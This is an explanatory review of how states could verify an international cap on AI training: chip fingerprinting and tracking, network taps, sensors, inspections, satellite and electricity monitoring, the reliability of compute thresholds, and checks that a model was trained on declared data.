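Much of this work goes back to *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), which proposed that each AI chip save a fingerprint of the weights in its memory at random moments. The developer would keep a record of every training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the weights. When an inspector found a fingerprint, the developer would have to produce the training record that led to those weights. Governments would also track chips from the factory, so that nobody could build up an undeclared stock.

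Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one, because a large run has to use many of them. Even at full utilisation, a developer needs at least 12,860 H100s to exceed 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in 90 days. If it owns a million, at least 1.29% of them took part. The probability that a random sample of *s* chips includes none of those used is at most (1 − 0.0129)<sup>*s*</sup>, which falls below 10% once *s* reaches 178. Full utilisation is the hardest case for the inspector, because a less efficient run would occupy more chips and be easier to find.

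Shavit's full formula also allows for chips that took part but saved no fingerprint:

*s* ≥ [ln(1 − *p*) / ln(1 − (*H* / *aTC*)(1 − e<sup>−*fT<sub>m</sub>*</sup>))] × (*T<sub>m</sub>* / *T*)

Here *p* is the desired probability of detection, *H* the threshold in FLOP, *a* the operations a chip can perform in a day, *C* the number of chips, *T* the length of the run in days, *f* the average number of fingerprints per chip per day, and *T<sub>m</sub>* the days between rounds of inspection. The guarantee covers only runs that reach at least twice the threshold. Until a run crosses the threshold, its fingerprints look the same as those of a legal run, so the inspector needs enough time after the crossing to find incriminating ones. A government can compensate by setting *H* to half the real limit.

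To see whether the plan was practical, Shavit assumed there were 10 million chips in the world, each three times as fast as an H100. Inspectors would need to carry out about 232,000 chip inspections a year to have a 90% chance of catching a run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP within 30 days of its end. If one inspector could check 1,000 chips a year, that would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

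Shavit treated a stock of ten million chips as a future case, since it was more than five times the world's stock in 2022. *How to Catch a GPU* cites a count of 20.2 million by the research group Epoch AI. The two counts may not cover exactly the same chips, but the world has clearly passed ten million. The required sample is proportional to the stock and inversely proportional to the training threshold. The draft treaty would ban training above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. For that threshold and 20.2 million chips at H100 speed, Shavit's formula gives about 1.5 million inspections a year, which would require some 1,500 inspectors. An agency of that size would be large, but its cost would be small compared with that of the chips.

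The chips have turned out to be a bigger problem than the number of inspectors. Shavit acknowledged that hundreds of thousands of chips already in use lacked the necessary security features and that adding them might be impossible. There are now millions of older chips. Shavit also expected a well-equipped government to be able to defeat the security of a chip in its possession, and relied on physical inspection to reveal the tampering. Later proposals put more of the monitoring outside the chip.

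### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, three of them technical and three dependent on people. Each layer is a set of methods that, if fully developed, could check both declared and undeclared activity on its own.

The most direct layer uses security features inside AI chips. Secure boot restricts a chip to approved system software, which could sign a record of the code and data in each job. Chips could also block forbidden work. No other layer gives as clear a view of a computation, but this one depends on hardware that the suspected party owns and that an untrusted company may have designed. Such features have a poor security record. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security component that had a high official certification. If inspectors found a flaw in the hardware, the owners might have to replace the chips, and Baker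 and colleagues put the price of four million H100s at $120 billion.

Separate devices, such as network taps, avoid some of these problems. A tap would copy a random sample of the data passing between chips, and the inspector would compare it with the declared job. Engineers could add simple taps to existing data centres, but to see all the traffic they would have to redesign networking equipment that is proprietary or packaged together with the chips. A tap is also useless if the traffic is encrypted and the inspector lacks the key.

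Another technical layer uses sensors for compute accounting, measuring power, temperature or electromagnetic signals. If a job takes longer or draws more power than it should, the chips may also have been doing something else. To confirm that the declared job took place at all, the inspector needs recomputation, which means rerunning a sample of the declared work on trusted machines. Sensors suit older chips and are simple to build, but precise accounting might need one for every chip, which would mean making and installing millions of them. Even then, a small violation could fall within the margin of error.

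Three layers of verification depend on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Large AI projects employ many people, any of whom might reveal a violation. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 named 287 contributors and Google DeepMind's on Gemini named 1,254, without counting everyone who built or maintained the data centres. Whistleblower programmes work best if staff can meet inspectors regularly, so that an employer can't easily cut off contact. Interviews may expose inconsistent stories even when nobody wants to talk. Intelligence agencies can work without the other side's cooperation, though they may be unable to show other countries their evidence.

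States could use these methods at short notice, but nobody knows how reliable they would be. A government could restrict a secret project to a few loyal and closely watched people, which would weaken all three layers at once. Baker and colleagues also expect AI systems to take over more of the engineering, leaving fewer people who could reveal such a project.

The number six therefore overstates the protection available today. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get round the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. They interviewed 18 experts and outlined a defence against every weakness they identified in these layers, but most of the defences have not been built. Combining layers still makes sense, because a government might need engineers to alter a sensor in order to defeat it, and each engineer is another possible whistleblower.

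### Inspectors in place of unfinished technology

Scher and Thiergart argue that if states needed an agreement before the technology was ready, physical access could often replace it. Inspectors would visit data centres, count the chips, look for tampering and install cameras to make sure that nobody removed any. The more technical alternative is for each chip to report its location. It would answer signals from servers around the world, and the delay in its replies would limit how far it could be from each server. But the chip signs its replies with a secret digital key, and someone who extracted the key could give a false location.

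The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher and Thiergart did this work, published a plain-language version in 2026. MIRI's *Summary* still says states could begin inspections almost at once, while secure chips need more research. It adds that companies now sell more chips designed specifically for inference. These would probably train a large model inefficiently, if at all, but a determined state might use them anyway, so inspectors could not safely leave them out of the count.

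As a crude fallback, the agreement can require the owner to switch off any group of chips whose activity inspectors can't establish, and the inspectors can confirm that the chips stay off. *How to Catch a GPU* treats this as the last guarantee for chips in monitored sites. It is reliable because confirming that a chip is idle is much easier than establishing what a busy one is doing. But switching chips off is expensive, and a state would agree to it only if it feared the alternative more than the loss of its data centres.

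Baker and colleagues list inspections only as a supplement to the six layers. They seem to value inspections less than Scher and Thiergart do, mostly because they are considering a different task. Baker and colleagues doubt that visits to suspicious places would find a well-hidden data centre, whereas Scher and Thiergart send inspectors mainly to sites that the owner has declared, where counting chips is straightforward.

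*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts ten methods by how much cooperation they need. This shows what a state could do before any agreement exists and what it would have to negotiate.

| What the other side must accept | Methods | A precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Little or nothing | Satellites and other remote sensing; whistleblowers; energy monitoring; customs data; financial intelligence | The International Atomic Energy Agency uses satellite images to assess states' declarations and plan visits. |
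| Visits by inspectors | Inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers | The New START treaty allowed 18 inspections a year to count missiles, warheads and bombers' weapons. |
| Rules on chip design | Chips that reveal their location; chips that report forbidden uses | Nvidia made graphics chips that could detect when their owners were using them to mine a cryptocurrency. |

The methods that need no cooperation can reveal a large building, an unusual demand for electricity or a surge in chip imports, but much less about what happens inside the building. Wasil and colleagues suggest roughly estimating the number of operations from a data centre's energy use, but they expect this to catch only large violations. The 20,000 chips in the example would use about 43 million kilowatt-hours in 90 days. An outsider who learned this figure could estimate how many chips had been running,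 but would still be unsure how heavily they were used. Wasil and colleagues describe their list of methods as a first step. They drew it from the literature and informal interviews, and did not test the methods against anyone trying to cheat.

A national regulator can compare a company's declaration with electricity bills, chip invoices and rental contracts. To make a false declaration match, the company would have to falsify many documents held by different firms. A state that controls all those firms could do this much more easily.

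### Finding undeclared data centres

*How to Catch a GPU* describes the search for hidden data centres as the weakest part of verification. Epoch AI has matched only 15% of the 20.2 million chips to specific buildings, although it looked only for large sites that it could confirm from public sources. It traced the ownership of 15.7 million chips to particular companies. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed about 1.1 million to China and the rest to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners.

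*How to Catch a GPU* estimates that investigators could trace many of these chips too, which would leave around a million untraced. This is a very rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster, and there is no evidence that anyone has gathered these chips in one place. Intelligence agencies may also know where many of them are.

Satellites are good at detecting large data centres. A data centre with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size, while smaller sites can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or hotel. The evidence comes from one study, in which a program that classified satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed the four below it. Four is a small sample, and a better program or sharper images might find smaller sites. But the study did not test sites whose owners were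 trying to hide them. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that even sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s can't be ruled out if their owners deliberately conceal them.

Whether this is acceptable depends on the cap. At 40% utilisation, a hidden site with 10,000 H100s would take about 290 days to reach 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, giving whistleblowers and intelligence agencies most of a year to discover it. The same site would reach 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in 29 days and the draft treaty's limit of 10<sup>24</sup> in three. A strict cap is therefore much harder to verify than a loose one, even with the same instruments.

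Electricity records can help, but they produce many false alarms. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres above 10 megawatts at between 335 and 1,325 worldwide, most of which have nothing to do with training advanced AI. Cryptocurrency mines, paper mills and chemical plants also draw large amounts of power day and night. The draft treaty's commentary suggests that inspectors might visit every aluminium smelter to check that none has been secretly converted into a data centre. Unusual electricity use can justify a visit, but it is far too weak as evidence to support an accusation. However, governments can share electricity data more readily than most intelligence.

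Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips rather than searching for data centres. If inspectors record every new chip at the factory and follow it to a declared site, a hidden data centre can't grow without smuggled chips. Inspectors would then need to search thoroughly only once, for the chips that existed when the agreement began. This search becomes harder every year that governments wait, because factories keep making untracked chips.

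### Training across many sites

Inspectors look for large data centres because training has been most efficient when chips are close together and can exchange data quickly. Newer training methods need much less communication between chips, so a developer can divide a run among distant sites. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that start-ups have used these methods to train models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents. It warns that the largest training runs could cease to be physically visible within a decade if the methods keep improving, though it is unclear whether the methods can keep up with the most advanced models.

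Rahman calculates that developers could already exceed the compute thresholds in existing laws by spreading training over many small sites, at extra cost. He projects this from much smaller experiments and acknowledges substantial uncertainty at the largest scales. The largest published run of the kind he models used 4.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, about a two-hundredth of 10<sup>26</sup>. Still, a government that bases its checks on the size of buildings is relying on developers continuing to train in large data centres, and an agreement that restricted those data centres would give developers a reason to use smaller sites.

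Dispersed training weakens satellite and power monitoring the most, because each site may look ordinary. It weakens chip tracking less, because a dispersed run is less efficient and needs more chips in total, and a complete register makes them harder to assemble unnoticed. Dispersed runs also tend to involve more places and people, which gives whistleblowers more opportunities. Rahman therefore recommends combining chip registers with whistleblower programmes, inspections and ordinary intelligence work.

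A register has to include small groups of chips to work against dispersed training. The draft treaty would require owners to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, and Rahman wants a limit on memory as well. At that threshold, inspectors would have to deal with universities, hospitals and small companies as well as a few dozen giant data centres. If governments have to lower the cap as training becomes more efficient, inspectors would have to watch even smaller groups of chips as well.

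## How well does training compute indicate what a model can do?

Even if an inspector knows exactly how many operations went into training a model, a compute cap protects people only if models below it are less dangerous than models above it. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, divide that inference into three steps. Compute correlates with a model's loss (how badly it predicts the next token of a text), loss with its capabilities, and capabilities with risk. None of these correlations is perfect, so they call compute only "a very crude proxy" for risk.

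### The case for a crude proxy

The step from compute to loss has the most evidence behind it. Researchers have fitted formulas, known as scaling laws, to past training runs. A simple version is:

*L* = *E* + *kC*<sup>−*a*</sup>

Here *L* is the loss, *C* the training compute, and *E* the loss that would remain however much compute a developer used. The constants *k* and *a* are fitted to the data. Every tenfold increase in compute reduces the removable part of the loss by the same proportion, which would be about 29% if *a* were 0.15. Steady progress therefore takes exponentially more compute. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* puts the training compute of GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 at 4 × 10<sup>21</sup>, 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> and 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, so each perceptible improvement took about 70 times as much compute as the one before.

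The link from loss to capabilities is looser, but there is some evidence for it. In 2024 Meta released eight Llama 3 language models within eight months, too short a time for training methods to have changed much. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, a blog post by tmychow, used these models to estimate how test scores rise with the compute used in pre-training, the first large training run. GPT-4.5, with about ten times the pre-training compute of GPT-4, scored on or above that trend.

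Heim and Koessler add several practical advantages. A large training run costs millions of dollars, so developers plan it carefully and can estimate its compute before training starts, whereas they can test capabilities only once a model exists. The calculation costs little, and a company that rents out chips can check it without seeing the developer's data or code. With a given algorithm, a developer can't reduce compute without weakening the model, whereas it might lower the model's score on one test and lose little else. Finally, compute is expensive enough that a high threshold would exclude universities and small companies. Heim and Koessler estimated that 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would cost about $70 million in rented chips.

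Heim and Koessler therefore recommend compute thresholds as an initial filter. A model above the threshold would undergo capability tests and risk assessments, which would determine the safeguards it needs. False alarms do little harm, because a regulator can release the developer of a harmless model from further duties. Misses are more serious, because nobody examines a dangerous model that stays below the threshold. A treaty that bans all training above a cap goes further than their argument supports, because it uses compute alone to decide what is prohibited.

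Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, considers compute thresholds shortsighted and likely to fail. Small models were overtaking large ones. For example, Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed Falcon 180B, with 180 billion. Over two years, the best average score on a public leaderboard among models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77%.

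These comparisons are weaker evidence than they look because they are based on parameter counts rather than operations. Training a small model can take a lot of compute if the developer uses enough text. By the standard formula, training an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes 7.2 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, which is more than it takes to train a 176-billion-parameter model on 0.4 trillion tokens.

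Hooker's stronger argument is that scaling laws reliably predict only loss. Skill at writing code has improved predictably across ten orders of magnitude of compute, but other skills have improved erratically. Regulators may want to set a threshold just below the amount of compute at which a dangerous skill appears, but they have no formula for finding that amount. Hooker also found that no government had explained why it chose 10<sup>25</sup> or 10<sup>26</sup> as its threshold.

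Heim and Koessler replied that she had paid too little attention to what existing laws use thresholds for. Both sides accept that compute is a crude proxy, but they disagree on the practical question of how many dangerous models a filter based on it would miss.

Both papers predate the first reasoning models, and Heim has since moved closer to Hooker. He worked with Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) on a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, also titled *Training Compute Thresholds*. They acknowledged that the correlation between pre-training compute and capabilities had weakened. They still treat compute as the best proxy available before release, but mainly for identifying the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and they advise against using it to track a fixed level of capability over time. Hooker has kept to her position. In a later essay, *On the Slow Death of Scaling*,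 she again cites small models that outperform much larger ones and argues that the trend is systematic.

### More capability from the same compute

Developers keep finding model designs and training methods that need fewer operations. Sparse models, for example, use only some of their parameters for each token. A forum post, *How to update if pre-training is dead*, estimates that two sparse models from 2025, DeepSeek-R1-0528 and Kimi K2, each took about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP of pre-training, 100 to 200 times less than GPT-4.5. The post does not show that the models are equally capable, so this ratio does not measure efficiency. The time small models take to catch up is a better guide to efficiency. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, any capability of the most advanced models is likely to be widely available within a year in open models that run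 on a personal computer.

Some of this catching up comes from distillation, in which a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The student's training total normally excludes the compute used to train the teacher. Erben and colleagues cite 2023 experiments with GSM8K, a standard test of mathematical reasoning. Fine-tuning a 1.3-billion-parameter model on synthetic data (text written by another model) raised its score from 45% to 68%, using about 2% more compute. Models had previously needed about 34 billion parameters to reach 80%.

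The small models in such experiments were specialized and seemed to lack larger models' ability to reason across many fields. Distillation may therefore undermine a rule about one dangerous skill more than a rule about general capability.

Reinforcement learning after pre-training has most visibly weakened the link between training compute and capability. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 was probably the first model in its series to use less training compute than its predecessor, yet it did better on many useful tasks, such as coding and search. An inspector who ranked the two models by training compute, even with exact figures, would have put them in the wrong order for those tasks.

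Epoch AI explains the reversal by a change in how OpenAI divided its compute. Until 2024, most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Developers then used new methods to train models to reason at length before answering, which achieved the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer that had spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could get the same result by spending $20 million on pre-training and the same $2 million on post-training. The reduction is a rough estimate from limited data, varies between tests, and excludes the experiments needed to develop the methods. Epoch AI thinks the total compute for developing GPT-5, including experiments, was probably higher than for GPT-4.5.

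The news outlet Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP of pre-training to continue the pattern of earlier generations. Its smaller size led some commentators to declare that scaling was over. Epoch AI disagreed, and in September 2025 it expected GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5. It reasoned that expanding post-training had taken little extra compute only because post-training started as such a small share of the budget, and that at its rate of growth it would soon take up much of it.

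The Llama 3 trend and the GPT-5 reversal are compatible. More compute still produces a better model when the training method stays the same, but compute is a poor basis for comparing models trained by different methods. An inspector comparing rival companies or states will usually face different methods, and the most important details of those methods will be secret.

A developer can also improve a finished model without training it further. It can have the model write several answers and keep the best, give it a search engine or other tools, or let it work through a task in many steps. Some models accept so much text at once that a user can supply whole books. Hooker points out that a user could supply sensitive biological data this way, and that the training compute would not reflect it.

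Measurements of these gains are older and rougher than the GPT-5 comparison. Heim and Koessler cite a 2023 estimate that enhancements after pre-training can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. *Beyond Training* puts the possible effect of extra inference compute higher, at a hundredfold. Heim and Koessler expected such enhancements to improve all models but not to let small ones skip several generations, partly because some of the techniques work better on larger models. GPT-5 fits that expectation only loosely. It overtook a model with more training compute, but Epoch AI estimates that the new methods were worth about a tenfold increase in training compute, while a full GPT generation had meant about a hundredfold increase.

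### How fast a threshold goes out of date

Published estimates of algorithmic progress, the yearly fall in the compute needed for a given level of performance, vary widely. A common figure is about 3× a year. Another central estimate is about 6×, with a range from 1× (no progress) to 50×. Estimates of catch-up progress, the fall in the compute needed to match a capability that someone has already achieved, run from 16× to 60× a year.

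The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Estimates based on loss that count only better designs and training algorithms are low, while those based on test scores also include gains from better data, post-training and distillation. Catch-up estimates are higher still because followers can learn from the leader's published methods and train on its model's outputs, neither of which helps the leader advance. Heim and Koessler found no agreement on which measure of performance to use, or at what stage of a model's development to apply it. Suitable experiments are also scarce because testing one change at a time at full scale is extremely expensive.

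If the compute needed for a capability falls by a factor of *g* each year, a capability that takes 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP today will take 10<sup>26</sup> / *g*<sup>*t*</sup> after *t* years. The choice of estimate for *g* therefore matters a great deal for a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

| Yearly progress | Compute needed after one year | After two years | Time until a tenth of the compute is enough |
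|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 3.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 25 months |
| 6× | 1.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 2.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 15 months |
| 16× | 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 3.9 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 10 months |
| 60× | 1.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 2.8 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 7 months |

The last two rows are the least certain, because nobody knows whether such rapid catch-up can continue for two years or applies to every skill. Even the rate in the first row would be a problem for inspectors. After two years of progress at 3× a year, a hidden site with 10,000 H100s would need about 32 days, instead of 290, to train a model as capable as one that takes 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP today. At 6× a year, it would need about eight days. Algorithmic progress therefore makes a compute cap less relevant to the risk and leaves less time to detect a violation.

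### Repairing the threshold

The obvious fix is to lower the threshold as algorithms improve. To keep the same capability out of reach, a threshold that began at 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would have to fall to about 10<sup>25</sup> after two years of 3× annual progress, and it would then cover many more developers. At Heim and Koessler's price, the run that cost $70 million would cost about $8 million after those two years, or about $4 million if chips also continued to double in value for money every 2.1 years. With 6× annual progress and the same improvement in chips, it would cost about $1 million. More parties would be able to afford a violation each year.

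A very low initial cap keeps capabilities out of reach for longer. The draft treaty's limit is 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, so a capability that takes a hundred times as much compute today would remain out of reach for about four years if the compute required fell threefold each year, or two and a half years if it fell sixfold. During that time, the cap would also forbid many models weaker than existing ones.

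Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU's threshold from 10<sup>25</sup> to 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. They expect the lower figure to capture too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk, and regulators have limited staff to examine them. Heim and Koessler say a threshold might also rise because society may learn to defend itself against a capability that was once dangerous. This reasoning suits a regulator that wants early warning about new models, but not a treaty meant to keep a particular capability from existing, because a rising threshold makes that capability legal to build.

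Another way to improve the measure is to count more of the compute used to develop a model. In 2024, Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only pre-training, because fine-tuning usually added around 1% more compute and other companies might fine-tune the same model many times. A year later, Erben and colleagues recommended counting post-training by default. By then, DeepSeek had spent about a fifth of R1's compute on post-training, a shift that Erben and colleagues say they would not have predicted a year earlier.

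One proposed rule for counting training compute includes any computation that directly updates the final model's parameters or creates training material that depends on the model's current state. The second part matters for systems like AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Choosing each move took about 5.4 × 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP, while training on that move took only about 10<sup>11</sup>, so counting only the training steps would have missed more than 99% of the compute.

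Erben and colleagues would generally leave out the compute used to generate synthetic data, because many developers can reuse the same text and an auditor can't easily tell which model wrote it. They acknowledge that this conflicts with a recital of the EU AI Act that lists synthetic data generation among the activities to count. But if a teacher model supplies detailed training signals for one particular student model, they would count the compute used to produce those signals, but not the compute used to train the teacher.

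If a student model's training compute leaves out the teacher's, the student can gain much of the teacher's ability with little recorded compute. Including it would be absurd, because a small model trained on a few thousand answers from a 10<sup>26</sup>-FLOP teacher would count as a larger project than the teacher itself. Erben and colleagues see no reliable way to assign the student a share of the teacher's compute in proportion to what it gained.

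A complete count would also not restore the old relationship between compute and capability. In Epoch AI's illustration, reaching the same performance costs a total of $22 million with the new methods and $202 million without them. The small models that improved at mathematics needed only 2% more compute to do so, and counting it would hardly change their rank. The rule also lets developers leave operations out of their detailed records if those operations together make up less than 20% of the total, although a regulator can ask for them. A small amount of additional training can therefore greatly improve a particular skill and still go unrecorded.

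Regulators could rank models against the current frontier instead of using a fixed compute threshold. Erben and colleagues suggest tying the threshold to the largest known training runs, for example at a tenth of their compute, and reviewing it twice a year. Hooker would select the top 5 to 10% of models each year by an index of several measures. Both methods give regulators a predictable workload and don't require estimates of algorithmic progress.

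A relative threshold, however, stops covering older models as the frontier advances. Erben and colleagues report that training compute for notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. At that pace, a model at the frontier today would fall below a tenth of the largest run within 17 to 20 months, though it would be no less dangerous. A cap defined this way would not restrain developers for long, because each larger run would raise the limit for everyone else.

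Heim and Koessler suggest combining compute with other criteria, such as capability tests or numbers of users. They advise regulators not to use "effective compute" for now. This measure converts algorithmic improvements into the amount of extra training compute that would have had the same effect, but the result depends on how performance is measured, and outsiders would need to know a company's methods to check it. The law firm Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* notes that the EU can already classify a model as high-impact on the basis of benchmarks. A distilled model that stays below 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP may therefore still face the stricter duties.

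Erben and colleagues also propose using performance to check the declared compute. If a model performs unusually well for the compute declared, the regulator would investigate further. The weaker the link between compute and capability, the less such a finding proves. The developer may have concealed part of its training run, or it may have found a better algorithm or used a good teacher model. It would want to keep the algorithm secret whether or not it had cheated.

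### Which capability, and for whom?

Erben and colleagues find that training compute weakly predicts a model's average performance across many tasks, and that substantial pre-training seems to be necessary before post-training works well. Compute does not reliably predict performance on an individual task. An inspector who finds a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP can reasonably expect a broadly capable model, but can't infer whether it is good at virology, logistics or breaking into networks. Nor can the inspector tell from compute whether the developer trained the model to refuse dangerous requests.

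In biology, training compute can overstate or understate the risk a model poses. The 2023 US executive order on AI, since revoked, set a separate reporting threshold of 10<sup>23</sup> operations for models trained primarily on biological sequence data. Hooker reports that one such model, xTrimoPGLM, exceeded it sixfold without appearing to pose a distinctly greater risk than earlier ones. Heim and Koessler write that specialised biological tools generally need about 100 times less compute than general-purpose models. A threshold set for general-purpose models would therefore miss these tools, and lowering it enough to include them would cover a large number of laboratories.

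Training compute does not show who will benefit from a model, either. A rival state with a correct compute figure still could not tell from it whether the model was meant for hospitals or for an intelligence service. Heim and Koessler note that risk also depends on how many people want to misuse a model, how capable they are, how well society can defend itself, and whether the model helps attackers more than defenders.

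The type of training data can indicate a model's skills better than the amount of compute, but a rule based on data can also miss capable models. Hooker points out that a developer could have avoided the lower compute threshold for biological models by keeping biological sequences below half of its training data. Galactica-120B, a language model trained mainly on other material, could still work with biological sequences.

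## What can training data and code tell an inspector?

Training data can reveal more about a model's skills than compute does, so an inspector could ask the developer for records of what the model was trained on and how.

| Record | What it could reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of sources | Broad types of data, such as web pages, computer code or genetic sequences | The inspector has to take it on trust. |
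| The dataset | Whether particular documents or subjects are present | It may be incomplete, and nobody can read it all. |
| Training code | How the model learned from each piece of data | The code may do something other than train. |
| Intermediate copies of the model | Whether the declared data could have produced the model | The inspector needs the weights and suitable chips. |
| Reinforcement learning tasks and scoring programs | Which behaviour the developer rewarded | The answers the model learned from do not exist until training. |

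The EU requires developers to publish a summary of their training content, but summaries can leave out what an inspector most needs. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) notes that several leading developers had mentioned filtering harmful text out of their data, but none had given precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they checked the result.

Even the full dataset can mislead an inspector who has not seen the code. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) tested a method that leaves medical text in the dataset while the code prevents the model from learning to predict it. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) used unwanted text to train the model in reverse, so that it became worse at predicting such text. An inspector who found dangerous papers in either dataset might wrongly conclude that the developer had taught the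 model their contents.

Reinforcement learning tasks may reveal the most about a developer's aims, because the scoring program defines success. If a program awards points for taking control of a test server, the developer is training the model to hack, whatever the project is called. But a company that wants to find weaknesses in its own servers might use the same task.

### Proving which data a developer used

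An inspector who receives a dataset still has to establish that the developer trained the model on it. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes that the developer hand over a transcript of the training run, containing the data, the code and settings, and copies of the weights saved at regular intervals (checkpoints). An inspector could rerun all of it, but a government that did this for every model would need as much compute as all the developers together. Choi and colleagues therefore looked for ways to detect a false transcript using less compute.

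In their method, the developer runs every item of data through a hash function before training. This produces a short code that changes completely if even one bit of the item changes. These codes and a random number determine the model's initial weights and the order of the data. If the developer later replaces a forbidden document with a harmless one, the new dataset produces a different order, which doesn't match the checkpoints.

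The inspector then tests whether each checkpoint came from the data declared for it. A model does unusually well on text it has just seen, and the effect fades as training continues. For an item *d* and a checkpoint *W*, the memorisation score is:

*M*(*d*, *W*) = average loss of *W* on text kept out of training − loss of *W* on *d*

The score normally peaks at the first checkpoint after the model trains on *d*. If the score has no such peak for the declared data, the developer probably invented the checkpoint or trained on something else.

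The change in this score from one checkpoint to the next can also reveal skipped data. Suppose the inspector picks a threshold so that the change is below it for 10% of the held-out items. If the developer skipped all the declared data, the change should be below that threshold for about 10% of the declared items too. If it is below the threshold for only 4%, the developer skipped at most about 40% of the declared items.

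Finally, the inspector measures how far the weights moved between checkpoints and reruns any segment with a suspicious jump, along with a few random ones. The rerun never matches exactly, because chips introduce small random differences. The inspector accepts a segment if the mismatch is small compared with the distance the weights moved:

‖*Ŵ<sub>i</sub>* − *W<sub>i</sub>*‖ / ½(‖*Ŵ<sub>i</sub>* − *W*<sub>*i*−1</sub>‖ + ‖*W<sub>i</sub>* − *W*<sub>*i*−1</sub>‖) < *ε*

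Here *W*<sub>*i*−1</sub> and *W<sub>i</sub>* are the declared checkpoints at the start and end of the segment, *Ŵ<sub>i</sub>* is the result of the rerun, and *ε* is the tolerance. A smaller *ε* catches more cheating but produces more false alarms. With a sample of 1% of the data, the checks on order and memorisation take about 1.3% as much compute as the original training, not counting reruns.

Choi and colleagues simulated several frauds on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, saving a checkpoint every 1,000 steps for 18,000 steps. In one fraud, the developer hid the data used early in a training run by replacing the start of that run with the start of another. The weights jumped where the two runs met, and the later checkpoints showed no sign of having memorised the earlier declared data. Inventing intermediate checkpoints to smooth the jump also failed, because the invented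 checkpoints lacked the memorisation peaks. The tests could detect skipped data even when the developer left out only 5% of a segment.

Undeclared additions were harder to catch. The memorisation test cannot detect them because the inspector does not know which items to test. When Choi and colleagues added 5% computer code to one segment, the weights changed by a suspiciously large amount, and rerunning the segment exposed the difference. But a developer can make this change smaller by also skipping some declared data, and the inspector must then choose which segments to rerun at random. Rerunning two of the 18 segments would give a one-in-nine chance of picking the altered one. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method would miss a modest addition to a few segments.

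It also does not work for reinforcement learning, because the developer cannot fix the order of data the model has not yet generated. This matters more now than in 2023, because developers do much more of their training with reinforcement learning.

Another weakness is that the developer supplies the code. Baker and colleagues describe a developer whose "training" program copies finished weights out of a file disguised as data. As a defence, they suggest requiring the code to follow the standard structure of training:

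*W*<sub>*i*+1</sub> = *W<sub>i</sub>* + *u*(*g*<sub>1</sub>, …, *g<sub>i</sub>*)

Each *g<sub>i</sub>* is a gradient, which shows how to change the weights to reduce the loss on one batch of data, and *u* is a short rule that turns gradients into an update. The inspector would run each part of the program in isolation and check the gradients with a trusted program. This would prevent the developer from overwriting the weights directly and let the inspector concentrate on the code that defines the model and its loss.

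Baker and colleagues also suggest checks on the data itself. Inspectors could trace a random sample back to its sources, compare how often tokens appear with what is normal for that type of data, or have an AI model look for anything odd. These checks might expose a developer who had disguised genetic sequences as another type of data. But Baker and colleagues do not know which combination of checks would rule out every forgery.

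### Proving that nothing else went in

Safety rules about training data usually forbid certain data, so the inspector needs to confirm that the developer did not use it. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* lists this as an unsolved problem. Records of the permitted data a developer used are not enough to show that it used nothing else. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), which proposes a public trust to supply training data, points out that a developer could train on its own private collection first and on the trust's data afterwards.

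Cryptographic proofs that show only that a developer used a particular dataset have the same limitation. A zero-knowledge proof can convince an inspector that a calculation is correct without revealing the information that went into it. *ZKPROV* (2025) uses such proofs to link a model's answers to a dataset that an authority, such as a hospital, has approved. The link could reassure a patient that the model learned from approved records, but on its own it does not show that the model learned only from those records.

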